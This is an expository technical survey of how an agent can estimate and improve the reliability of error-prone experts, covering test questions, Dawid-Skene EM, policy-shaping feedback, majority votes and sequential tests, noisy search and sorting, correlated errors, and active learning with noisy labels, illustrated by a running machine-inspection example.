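Assuming the same expert error rate in every situation can leave an agent worse off than never asking, because agents tend to ask about hard cases and experts tend to err on them. Suppose half of an agent's decisions are easy, with an unaided error of 0.1, and half are hard, with an unaided error of 0.4. The expert is wrong 20% of the time overall, and each question adds 0.05 to the loss. An agent that assumes a uniform error rate expects a loss of 0.25 from asking, so it asks only about the hard cases. But suppose the expert errs on 2% of easy cases and 38% of hard ones, which still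 averages 20%. Asking then gives a loss of 0.43 on a hard case, compared with 0.4 for deciding alone, and 0.07 on an easy case, compared with 0.1. The agent's average loss is 0.265, compared with 0.25 if it never asked and 0.235 if it asked only about the easy cases.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the single error rate, and they don't offer the theorem as evidence of how accurate real users are. Their replay of forty people's conversation histories doesn't test users' accuracy either, because stored annotations answered the assistant's questions and the error rate was zero by design. The inequality remains correct if ε is the expert's error rate in the situation at hand, with errors on both sides weighted by how much harm they do and by how likely each side is. To use it in this form, an agent has to know how often the expert errs on each kind of question and in each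 direction.

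## Finding out how reliable the expert is

At a fee of 1.5, the mechanic in the machine example is worth asking only if his accuracy is above 0.65. If it is 0.7, the operator gains 0.6 per question on average after paying him, and if it is 0.6, she loses 0.7. To find out how accurate he is, she can test him on machines whose condition she already knows, wait to see whether his verdicts turn out to be correct, or compare him with other mechanics. Each method relies on an assumption that can be false without her noticing.

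### Test questions

Suppose she knows the condition of twenty machines and decides to hire him if he judges at least fourteen of them correctly. A mechanic with accuracy 0.6 passes this test 25% of the time, and one with accuracy 0.7 fails it 39% of the time. To bring both risks down to 5%, she needs about 240 machines. The usual approximation for the number of questions needed to separate accuracies q₁ and q₂ at that level of risk is

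n ≈ 2.7 × (√(q₁(1 − q₁)) + √(q₂(1 − q₂)))² / (q₂ − q₁)².

The number of questions needed to tell two accuracies apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them, so small differences take many questions to detect. About twenty questions are enough to tell an accuracy of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

Few people who hire crowd workers test them that heavily. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that they typically use a fixed 10–30% of each worker's questions as tests. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler) works out the best share when each worker answers a fixed number of questions. It deals with numerical answers, such as guesses at prices, and assumes that each worker has a consistent bias, too high or too low by their own amount. If k of a worker's ℓ answers go to tests, the mean squared error of the final estimates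 is proportional to (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k), which is smallest when k is about √ℓ. A worker who answers 100 questions should get nine tests. The other 91 answers are then worth about as much as 82 from an unbiased worker, compared with about 49 if the worker got one test or fifty.

Nine tests are enough here because Liu and colleagues pool the answers of many workers, so mistakes in scoring individuals largely cancel out. The operator has to judge only one man, so she has no other scores to offset a mistake about him.

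A test score predicts later accuracy only if the tests resemble the real questions. If an expert errs mainly on hard cases, a test made of easy ones will greatly overstate their reliability. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) therefore recommends qualification tests that cover the different questions in a task. The expert must also treat tests and real questions alike, which is hard to ensure when the pool of tests is small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions workers who flag test questions that come up repeatedly. Bragg and colleagues describe programs that answer the known tests correctly and guess at everything else.

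### Comparison with later outcomes

The operator could skip the tests and keep a record of how the mechanic's verdicts turn out, but the record will be biased because she only runs the machines he calls sound. If his accuracy is 0.8, he calls 62% of machines sound, and 90% of those are sound. Only 63% of the machines he calls faulty are faulty, but she doesn't run those, so she never discovers his mistakes about them. From her record, she would estimate his accuracy at 90% instead of 80%.

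She could correct the record by running a few condemned machines picked at random, at an expected loss of about 9 each. If she is confident that 70% of machines are sound and that he is equally accurate on sound and faulty ones, she can avoid this loss by estimating his accuracy, q, from how often he says "sound". That rate is 0.3 + 0.4q, so a rate of 62% implies an accuracy of 0.8. The estimate will be wrong if either assumption is wrong.

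A long record from earlier jobs would help, but Liu and colleagues point out that such records are hard to keep for anonymous workers and may come from very different tasks.

### Agreement among experts

An agent that has no known answers or outcomes to check experts against can still compare the experts with each other. The standard method is a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes it as one of the earliest attempts to compute reliability explicitly. The model estimates the true answers and each expert's error rates together, using expectation-maximization (EM). One step scores the experts against the current best guess at the true answers, and the next revises that guess, giving more weight to experts with better scores.

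Suppose three mechanics, Ann, Bob and Carl, each inspect the same four machines.

| Machine | Ann | Bob | Carl | Starting probability of "sound" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | sound | sound | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | sound | sound | faulty | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | faulty | faulty | sound | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | faulty | faulty | faulty | 0 | 0.02 |

Each machine's starting probability of being sound is the share of mechanics who said "sound" about it. These probabilities add up to 2, so the expected number of sound machines is two out of four. Ann said "sound" about machines 1 and 2, which account for 1.67 of that 2, so her estimated accuracy on sound machines is 0.83. Carl said it about machines 1 and 3, which account for 1.33, so his is 0.67. The same calculation for faulty machines gives the same figures here, but the model estimates the two rates separately, so it can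 detect a bias toward one answer.

The second step applies Bayes' rule to each machine. If machine 2 is sound, the probability of the three mechanics' answers about it is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.23. If it is faulty, the probability is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.019. If sound and faulty machines are equally common, the probability that machine 2 is sound rises to 0.93. Recalculating the mechanics' accuracy with the new probabilities gives 0.95 for Ann and Bob and 0.53 for Carl. Further rounds move Ann and Bob toward 1 and Carl toward 0.5, which is the accuracy of random guessing.

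Four machines are too few to justify that much confidence, but the method can work well on larger sets. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which reliabilities estimated from agreement were almost as good as those estimated with all the true answers. However, the method needs many answers per worker and several workers per question, so Bragg and colleagues consider it too slow for weeding out bad workers early.

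The procedure also depends on the experts making their mistakes independently. Suppose Ann and Bob trained at the same garage and learned the same wrong rule, and machine 2 is actually faulty and machine 3 actually sound. Carl is then right about all four machines and the other two are right about half, but the table of answers is the same, so the procedure will still rate Carl as no better than a coin flip. If all three had learned the wrong rule, there would be no disagreement to investigate.

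Collecting more answers can't reveal a bias that all the workers share. In the model that Liu and colleagues use for numerical answers, each answer is the true value plus the worker's bias plus random noise. Adding 5 to every true value and subtracting 5 from every bias leaves all the answers unchanged, so no analysis of the answers can tell the two situations apart. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, every student tended to guess too low, which could be discovered only by comparing the guesses with the real prices.

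A few test questions can set the baseline for judging workers' reliability, and agreement between workers can supply the rest of the information. If the model of the workers is right, the best number of tests per worker falls to about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of questions each worker answers and n is the number of real questions. For example, workers who each answer 100 questions need five tests when there are 400 real questions. But when Liu and colleagues simulated workers with biases and analyzed their answers as if they had none, almost half of all answers had to be to test questions, and combining tests with agreement still did worse than scoring workers on the tests alone.

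### "Right" and "wrong" as answers

An expert may also comment on what an agent has just done. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise for a reinforcement learning agent whose actions a person labels "right" or "wrong". Each label is correct with probability C. If an action is optimal, the chance of r "right" and w "wrong" labels is proportional to C^r(1 − C)^w, and if it isn't, the exponents swap. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is optimal as

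C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D), where D = r − w.

The agent multiplies this by the probability that its own experience of rewards gives to the action, then rescales across actions.

The result depends heavily on C. With D = 2, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 is 94% sure that the action is optimal. If C is really 0.55, it should be only 60% sure, and would need D = 14 to be 94% sure. The assumed C can also change which action the agent prefers. Suppose the agent has two actions, and its own experience gives the labeled one a probability of only 0.3 of being optimal. Two "right" labels raise this to 0.87 if C = 0.8 but only to 0.39 if C = 0.55. D also doesn't reflect how often the labels conflict. Twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels give D = 2 as well, though a labeler who contradicts himself that often is very unlikely to be right 80% of the time.

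Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. They simulated the feedback from hand-marked optimal actions, so they could vary C and how often feedback arrived. They averaged 500 runs of 300 games and compared Advise with three methods that turn feedback into rewards. Each score is the gain in reward over the same agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With constant, perfect feedback, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When feedback arrived half the time and C was 0.8, Advise scored higher than the best of the others in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). In the hardest Pac-Man condition, one of the other methods scored −2.87, while Advise matched the agent without feedback.

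Advise used the correct C in those comparisons. In a separate test, the true C was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1. With 0.55, it lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. With 1, it learned faster than with the correct value, though Griffith and colleagues warn that too high a value can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Two years later, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) tested the algorithm with 26 volunteers, who labeled moves in recorded Pac-Man games on two boards. The agent assumed C = 0.7 for everyone. Over 1,000 games of learning on the first board, it averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with feedback from a simulated labeler, and 462 with feedback from the volunteers. On the second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

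The volunteers did better than the simulated labeler because it knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong. Using it as an answer key would therefore have counted some of the volunteers' correct answers as errors. The experiment shows that a rough guess at C was good enough for this task, but not how accurate the volunteers were, because the researchers set C themselves.

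The volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time on average. The agent learned faster when it took silence to mean "good", even with volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad". This may be partly because the recorded moves were better than random, so treating them all as good would have helped anyway.

Cederborg and colleagues also note that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If such errors always repeat and C = 0.8, ten "right" labels from the same person justify only 80% confidence that the move is right, while the formula gives 99.9999%.

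### Estimating C during learning

Griffith and colleagues left the estimation of C to later work. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) used an EM procedure to estimate a separate C for each labeler. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) developed the method further in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. The method resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that it also uses the agent's own experience of rewards as evidence.

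Suppose an agent has two actions, and its experience makes it 90% sure that the first is optimal. A labeler has called that action "right" three times and "wrong" once. The algorithm starts with C = 0.5, so at first the labels don't affect the 90%. The expected share of correct labels is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.7, which becomes the new C. With C = 0.7, the labels raise the agent's confidence to 98%, which in turn raises C to 0.74. The algorithm repeats this until the values settle, then averages over the situations the agent meets.

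Rewards don't depend on what the labelers believe, so they can expose an error that all the labelers share. But they can do so only where the agent has already learned something, and its estimates are poor early in training. Yamagata and colleagues therefore give more weight to situations where the agent has larger value estimates and more feedback.

A test of the method on Pac-Man used eight simulated labelers with accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of all eight accuracies converged to the true values, and the agent outperformed one that assumed C = 0.8 for every labeler. A labeler with accuracy 0.2 was about as useful as one with accuracy 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the answers.

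Erskine and colleagues compared agents that estimated C with agents that fixed it at 0.8, while the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The estimating agents did well throughout, and the fixed agents did badly whenever 0.8 was wrong. But the best result came from fixing C at 0.8 when that was the true value, so an agent that already knows its expert's accuracy should use that figure. These experiments all used simulated labelers with a constant error rate, which suits a method that gives each labeler a single number. Yamagata and colleagues suggest separate estimates for different groups of situations, which could detect a labeler who is unreliable only in some of them.

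### Paying to learn whom to trust

A test question costs as much as a real one but doesn't help the operator judge the machine at hand. Suppose she thinks the mechanic's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7. Hiring him untested would lose her 0.05 per machine on average, so without a test she manages alone. Knowing his accuracy would be worth 0.3 per machine, because half the time she would hire him and gain 0.6. The test with 240 machines costs 360 in fees and, allowing for its occasional wrong verdicts, gains her about 0.27 for each later machine. It pays for itself only if she has more than about 1,350 machines still to judge. The test with twenty machines is unreliable, but it costs 30 and pays for itself after about 320 later machines.

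If she knew instead that his accuracy was either 0.7 or 0.9, even a free test would be worthless, because she would hire him in both cases.

Tests can also be spread out over the course of the work. Bragg and colleagues built a program that decides, after each answer, whether to give a worker a test question, give a real question, or dismiss the worker and hire another. It gains 1 point for each correct answer to a real question and loses points for each wrong one. If the employer wants 80% accuracy, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so only workers who are right more than 80% of the time raise the score on average. The program assumes that workers are either skilled or unskilled and may leave at any time. It also assumes that they may lapse into guessing, so even good workers are worth testing now and then. In trials that included real workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, it scored up to 111%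 higher than the fixed testing policies most employers use.

Choosing among several experts makes the problem harder. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studied how an agent should choose when it already knows how error-prone each expert is. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also has the agent decide when to ask. At each step, the agent either picks an option, whose payoff it receives but can't see, or pays an expert to compare two items. An expert with "rationality" β prefers the better item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value, so experts make more mistakes when the items are close in value. The experts all value the items the same way and differ only in β and price.

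In this setting, an expert who makes errors can be more useful to ask than a perfect one. In one example, the agent recommends conferences to a student and doesn't know how relevant each type of paper is. If benchmark papers are worth 5, one conference is best when application papers are worth 8, and another is best when they are worth 6. A perfect expert prefers application papers in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the answers which case it is in. An expert with β = 0.5 prefers them 82% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so about fifty answers would be enough to tell the cases apart. Too much noise removes this advantage. For the noisy professor in the paper's own example, who has β = 0.01, the two rates are 50.7% and 50.2%, and telling them apart would take more than 100,000 answers.

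Freedman and colleagues' agent keeps a belief about all the unknown values and simulates possible futures to decide whether to ask an expert and which one to ask. Over 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the conference problem, it earned more than agents that gathered feedback for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. Those agents based their estimates on the professor with β = 0.01, so some of the gap reflects a poor choice of expert. In a cleaner comparison, the same agent was given a random professor whenever it asked, and it usually failed to find the best conference.

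The agent still needs each expert's β. Freedman and colleagues estimate it as ln(1/P − 1), where P is how often the expert prefers the worse of two items. An expert who prefers the worse item 20% of the time scores 1.39, and one who prefers it 40% of the time scores 0.41. The agent has to know which item is worse, so it needs at least one test question, and it should ask every expert the same one so that their scores are comparable.

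Freedman and colleagues also applied their method to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "experts" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test, each with its own price and error rate. A policy that assigned patients to the trial's options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial than the agent that chose its tests carefully, because it saved the cost of testing. But it never learned which vaccine was best. The tests are worth their cost only if someone uses that knowledge after the trial.

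## Raising reliability with repeated questions and several experts

A mechanic who is right only 60% of the time may still be useful if the operator can ask him several times, or ask several mechanics like him. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose first that they are, as with the inspector who sometimes ticks the wrong box.

### Majority votes

If three experts each answer independently with accuracy q, their majority is right when all three are right, which has probability q³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), for a total of 3q² − 2q³. Voting raises an accuracy of 0.9 to 0.972, which removes most of the errors, but it raises an accuracy of 0.6 only to 0.648, which leaves nearly all of them.

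Even a large improvement may not be worth its price. In the machine example, replacing one opinion with reliability 0.9 by the majority of three raises the value of the advice from 4.7 to 5.64. If the operator asks for the third opinion only when the first two disagree, she buys 1.18 extra opinions on average. At 1.5 each, these cost 1.77 but add only 0.94 in value, so she should stop at one opinion.

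If each independent answer is correct with probability q, a majority vote needs five answers to reach 99% accuracy when q = 0.9 and about 130 when q = 0.6. After n answers, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by n(2q − 1) on average, but chance typically shifts that lead by about √n. The average lead is large compared with this variation only when n is large compared with 1/(2q − 1)², so the number of answers needed grows as 1/(q − 1/2)². Halving an expert's advantage over a coin flip, q − 1/2, therefore means asking about four times as many questions.

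### Stopping early

Asking a fixed number of experts wastes questions when the first answers all agree. The operator can instead keep a running score and stop when it is high or low enough. By Bayes' rule, each "sound" multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by q/(1 − q), and each "faulty" divides them by the same amount. She can use the logarithm of the odds as her score, adding ln(q/(1 − q)) after each "sound" and subtracting it after each "faulty". She starts at 0 if she has no idea whether the machine is sound, or at ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 if she is 70% sure that it is. She stops when the score reaches ln((1 − δ)/δ) or its negative, where δ is the probability of error she will tolerate.

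For δ = 1% the threshold is 4.6. An answer at 0.9 moves the score by 2.2, so from a score of 0 she stops when one verdict is three ahead of the other. An answer at 0.6 moves it by only 0.41, and she needs a lead of twelve. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, work out how long this takes. The score moves the right way with probability q and the wrong way with probability 1 − q, so it advances by (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)) per answer on average. Dividing the distance by this speed gives roughly

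n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ((2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q))).

Given that she can only ask for whole answers, the test takes on average just under 4 answers when q is 0.9 and about 59 when q is 0.6. The average for the weak expert is less than half the size of the fixed panel. Both factors in the denominator shrink in proportion to q − 1/2 as q approaches one half, so the average number of answers again grows in proportion to 1/(q − 1/2)².

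### How cheap a poor expert has to be

Information theory measures an answer in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. An answer of accuracy q carries at most

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, which is about 0.53 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.6. The better expert's answer therefore holds about 18 times as much information. If he charges 1.5, the weaker one sells information more cheaply only if his price is below about 0.08.

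That price overstates the weaker expert's value, because it assumes that the operator can use all the information he provides. To match one answer at 0.9 on a single yes-or-no question, she needs about 22 answers at 0.6 if she uses the sequential test, which lowers the break-even price to 0.07. If she has to fix the size of the panel beforehand, she needs about 40, and the price falls below 0.04. *A Tight Composition Theorem for the Randomized Query Complexity of Partial Functions* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) uses a simpler pricing rule, in which an answer costs the square of its bias 2q − 1, so an answer at 0.9 costs 16 times as much as one at 0.6. None of these figures includes the time it takes to collect the extra answers.

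### Searching with unreliable answers

The agent often needs answers to a chain of questions. For example, a binary search finds an item in an ordered list by asking which half it is in, then which quarter, and so on. After one wrong answer, the search looks only in the wrong half. Repeating every question until its answer is nearly certain makes this unlikely, but it uses many questions on points that soon stop mattering.

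Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, build on a better method. The agent keeps a probability for every position, asks about the point that splits the total probability most evenly, and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a production line has eight stages, one of which is faulty, and a check at any point shows with accuracy 0.9 whether the fault lies before or after it. One possible run looks like this:

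| Check after stage | Answer | Probability that stage 3 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 12.5% |
| 4 | before | 22.5% |
| 2 | after | 37.5% |
| 3 | before | 72.3% |
| 2 | after | 84.4% |
| 3 | before | 95.9% |

If the checks were perfect, the first three would have been enough. Because they can be wrong, the search repeats the checks on either side of the most probable stage. It never repeats the first check, after stage 4. If that check had given the wrong answer, stages 5 to 8 would still have kept a tenth of the probability, enough for later answers to raise it again.

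With a billion positions, the agent needs about 30 bits of information. That takes at least about 56 answers at 0.53 bits each, or about 1,030 at 0.03 bits each. In experiments with that many positions and an accuracy of 0.6, Gretta and Price's algorithm used 2.3 times fewer questions than plain repetition. It also works with experts who get worse near the boundary, because it accepts any position close enough to the true one. This suits problems such as finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where doses near the answer are hard to tell apart.

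With two algorithms from 2007, the number of questions grows more slowly with list length than it does with repetition. But Gretta and Price estimate that even the better of the two would need fewer questions than repetition only on lists of more than about 10 to the power 10¹¹ items.

### Sorting and finding the best

*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average number of questions needed for four basic tasks, up to a constant factor. In the table, D = (2q − 1) log₂(q/(1 − q)) is the speed of the sequential test in bits, and δ is the tolerated chance of a wrong final result.

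| Task with n items | Questions needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Decide whether any item is faulty | n/I + n log(1/δ)/D |
| Find the largest item by comparing pairs | n/I + n log(1/δ)/D |
| Place a new item in a sorted list | log n/I + log(1/δ)/D |
| Sort the items by comparing pairs | n log n/I + n log(n/δ)/D |

The first term in each row is the number of questions the agent needs at any reasonable level of confidence, and the second is the number it must add for greater confidence. These figures assume that the agent chooses each question based on the earlier answers. If it must choose all its questions beforehand, placing an item takes a number of questions proportional to n instead of log n.

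Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* that, for small δ, finding the largest of n items takes n log₂(1/δ)/D comparisons to leading order. With δ = 1%, that is about 2.6 comparisons per item at an accuracy of 0.9 and 57 at 0.6. Gu and Xu proved that sorting a long list takes (1/I + 1/D) n log₂ n comparisons. The factor 1/I + 1/D is 1 for a perfect expert, 2.28 at an accuracy of 0.9 and about 43 at 0.6. Before their proof, the factor at 0.9 was known only to lie between 1.88 and 6.21.

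Noise makes some questions much harder than others of the same size. To learn whether any of n machines is faulty, the operator can check each one to a fixed level of confidence and then recheck the few that look bad. If a machine is faulty, she can reach the wrong answer only by missing it, so the confidence she needs for each machine doesn't grow with n. But to learn whether the number of faulty machines is odd or even, she has to ask about each machine roughly log n times, because a single mistake about any of them makes the answer wrong.

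Gu, Li and Xu (2025) study the cases in between in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*. Deciding whether at least k machines are faulty, for k up to about half of them, takes n log(k/δ)/D questions when δ is small, so the number rises slowly with k. In *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026), the same researchers proved a minimum number of questions for every yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no facts. It depends on the function's *total influence*, which is the average number of facts that would each, if reversed alone, reverse the result. If the influence is J, the agent needs at least a constant times J log J questions. The odd-or-even question has the highest possible influence, n, so it needs at least a constant times n log n questions. The any-fault question has an influence close to zero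 when n is large, so the theorem sets no such minimum for it.

### When asking again adds nothing

These methods all need fresh answers to repeated questions, but an expert with persistent errors gives the same answer each time. The agent then has to ask different questions that bear on the same fact. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* studies this approach for sorting database records into groups that describe the same person or thing. Suppose a group contains five records, and a worker judges whether a new record matches a given one with accuracy 0.9. Asking about the same pair five times leaves the accuracy at 0.9, but asking once about each of the five records and taking the majority answer raises it to 0.991 if the errors on different pairs are independent.

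The algorithm in *Clustering with Noisy Queries* starts by finding reliable groups. It asks about every pair in a small sample and looks for the set of records with the greatest surplus of "same" over "different" answers. Once such a set is large enough, the algorithm treats it as part of a true group and tests each new record against a number of the set's members proportional to log n/(2q − 1)². With n records and k groups, it asks at most about nk log n/(2q − 1)² questions in total.

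The algorithm in *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xia and Huang, 2022) needs fewer questions. It first makes a quick guess at each record's group, which is right at least three times in four. It then checks only that guess thoroughly, using new members of the group, and sends the records that fail to another round. The number of records left over falls by about half each time, so all the rounds together use about twice as many questions as the first. For large n, the total is about n(k + log n)/(2q − 1)². With a million records and twenty groups, and ignoring constant factors, this is about an eighth of the earlier figure.

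Related questions can run out, however. If a record belongs to a group of two, only one question is directly about a true match, and further questions can't make up for a wrong answer to it. Sorting has the same problem. Only a direct comparison distinguishes two neighbors in the final order, so, as Gu and Xu note, no algorithm can reliably sort a long list perfectly if it can compare each pair only once. Earlier work they cite guarantees that, at error rates below 1/16, no item ends up more than a multiple of log n places from where it belongs.

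Agents also ask fewer questions by inferring some of the answers. If A matches B and B matches C, an agent can skip the question about A and C, but a mistake in one answer then spreads to the inferred ones. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates how many pairs end up wrongly joined or separated when one wrong answer says that two records from different groups match. The average is 2.5 pairs for two groups of four. For groups of size s, it grows roughly as 0.9 × s^(2/3), reaching about 23 pairs at 128 records per group.

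An agent can reduce the effect of wrong answers by treating answers as evidence that it may later overrule. In *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise*, Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki (2026) estimate the expert's error rate jointly with the groups in the data. Across 16 datasets, with error rates of up to 20%, their method had the best average rank of the methods compared.

### Panels that err together

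Asking several people instead of one removes persistent errors only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose that on a fraction ρ of questions every member of a panel repeats the same source, which has accuracy q, and that on the rest they answer independently with accuracy q. The correlation between any two members' errors is then also ρ. If M(n) is the accuracy of a majority of n independent experts, the accuracy of this panel is

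ρq + (1 − ρ)M(n).

As the panel grows, M(n) approaches 1, so the panel's accuracy approaches 1 − ρ(1 − q). With q = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, this limit is 0.97, slightly below the accuracy of three independent experts.

Correlation can even make extra experts harmful on some questions. Suppose instead that 90% of questions are ordinary, and each expert gets these right 96% of the time. The other 10% are trick questions, which each expert gets right only 36% of the time. Average accuracy is still 0.9, and the errors have a correlation of 0.36. But most experts get a trick question wrong, so adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

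| Size of panel | Independent errors | Shared source, ρ = 0.3 | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.925 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.913 |
| Very large | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.900 |

A very large panel is no better than one expert on trick questions. Such questions may explain why taking the majority of crowd workers' answers sometimes increased the number of errors in experiments for *Clustering with Noisy Queries*. They could also explain why a vote among fifteen language models on Colombian law was less accurate than the best single model.

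Few algorithms protect against correlated errors. *Improved Algorithms for Clustering with Noisy Distance Oracles* (2026) reports that its methods fail if answers are arbitrarily correlated, and mentions few studies that attempt the problem. The operator's best defense is to choose mechanics who trained in different places, even if they are somewhat less accurate. A majority vote of three independent mechanics, each with an accuracy of 0.88, has an accuracy of 0.960, compared with 0.950 for three mechanics at 0.9 who share a source 30% of the time.

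### Choosing whom to ask

Experts also differ in price and in how often they answer. Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell introduced *proactive learning* in 2008 to handle these differences. Standard active learning assumes a single expert who always answers, is always right and always charges the same. Proactive learning drops those assumptions. The agent chooses the question and the expert together, weighing how useful an answer would be against its price and the chance of not getting one.

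For a single question, an expert who answers with probability a and charges c per request is worth aV − c, where V is the value of his answer when he gives one. Suppose the operator can choose between three mechanics, who all charge even when they decline:

| Mechanic | Accuracy | Chance of answering | Fee | Value after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.95 | 100% | 2.5 | 2.85 |
| Eve | 0.90 | 60% | 1 | 1.82 |
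| Fay | 0.80 | 100% | 0.5 | 2.90 |

If the operator can ask only one of them, Fay is the best choice, although she is the least accurate. But the operator does better by asking Eve first and asking Fay only if Eve declines. This plan is worth 2.98, or 3.38 if Eve charges only when she answers. An expert who often declines, and seems the worst value on her own, can therefore be the right one to ask first, as long as another is available afterwards. The calculation assumes that a refusal tells the operator nothing about the machine. If Eve tends to decline when a machine is faulty, her refusals also give the operator useful information.

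### Crowds with unreliable members

An agent that wants to learn a general rule from a crowd doesn't need every label to be right. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies a crowd in which, for example, 70% of labelers are perfect and the rest may answer in any way, including by coordinated lying. Suppose the agent labels each example by a majority vote of randomly chosen labelers and wants a 99% chance that all the labels are right. In the worst case, it needs roughly 105 labelers per example for a thousand examples and about 180 per example for a million, because more examples leave more chances for a mistake.

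Awasthi and colleagues avoid this growth by learning the rule while they collect labels, instead of first determining the correct label for every example. They prove that if the rule can be learned efficiently from a perfect labeler, their algorithm can learn it from such a crowd with a constant average number of labels per example, however large the dataset. Each worker needs to label only one example.

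If fewer than half of the labelers are perfect, a majority vote can't be trusted, and the agent needs help from outside the crowd. Awasthi and colleagues allow it a few "golden queries" to an expert who is always right. If a fraction α of the crowd is perfect, at most 2/α golden queries are enough, and at α = 0.4 a single one can be enough. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are perfect and more than half mislabel an example. Once the expert gives the true label, the agent can dismiss everyone who got it wrong. That removes more than 50 workers and none of the perfect ones, so over 80% of those left are perfect.

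When nobody is perfect, the agent can still separate good labelers from bad ones if at least half are good and the gap between the groups is wide enough. Suppose each good labeler errs on at most 2% of examples and each bad one on at least 8%. Two good labelers then disagree on at most 4% of examples, while a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 6%. Awasthi and colleagues prove that by comparing answers, an agent can find all the good labelers and none of the bad, and that the number of questions per labeler grows only with the logarithm of the number of labelers. The agent may still not learn a good rule, because the good labelers may all make the same mistakes.

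## Learning a rule from a labeler who errs or abstains

An agent learning a general rule can get by with fewer labels if it chooses which examples to ask about. Suppose the operator wants to know how strongly a machine must vibrate before it counts as faulty. She measures vibration on a scale from 0 to 1 on which every level is equally common, and the mechanic labels any machine she shows him. She starts with a machine at 0.5. If he never errs and calls it faulty, the boundary lies below 0.5, and she tries 0.25 next. Each answer halves the range that can contain the boundary, so she can estimate it to within 0.01 after six questions and within 0.001 after nine. This kind of *active learning* needs about log₂(1/ε) questions to reach an error of ε. In *passive learning*, the operator has machines labeled as they happen to arrive. She then needs about 1/ε labels, or 100 for an error of 0.01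 and 1,000 for 0.001, because few of the machines fall close to the boundary.

### How noise reduces the advantage

When the mechanic errs, even the best rule sometimes disagrees with his labels. Theorists therefore usually measure a rule's *excess error*, which is how much more often it disagrees with the labels than the best rule of the same kind does.

In the simplest case, the mechanic has the same accuracy q at every level of vibration. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, derive upper and lower bounds on the number of labels the best algorithm needs in the worst case. For a threshold like the operator's, the upper bound is 1/(2q − 1)² times a power of log(1/ε), and the lower bound is a constant times 1/(2q − 1)². An accuracy of 0.6 multiplies the number of questions by about 25, but that number grows only slowly as ε shrinks. If the vibration levels are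 chosen at random, the number of labels needed is still proportional to 1/ε.

The advantage shrinks more if the mechanic gets worse near the boundary. Under the *Tsybakov condition*, his accuracy at a distance Δ from the boundary may be as low as ½(1 + CΔ^b), where C and b are constants. With C = 1 and b = 2, he is right only 50.5% of the time at a distance of 0.1. To detect such a small bias toward the right answer, the operator needs on the order of 1/Δ^(2b) questions, which is 10,000 here. With randomly chosen examples, she needs about 100,000 labels, because only about a tenth of them fall that close to the boundary. But misplacing the boundary adds less error where the labels are nearly as likely to be wrong as right. A boundary that is off by 0.1 gives an excess error of only about 0.0003.

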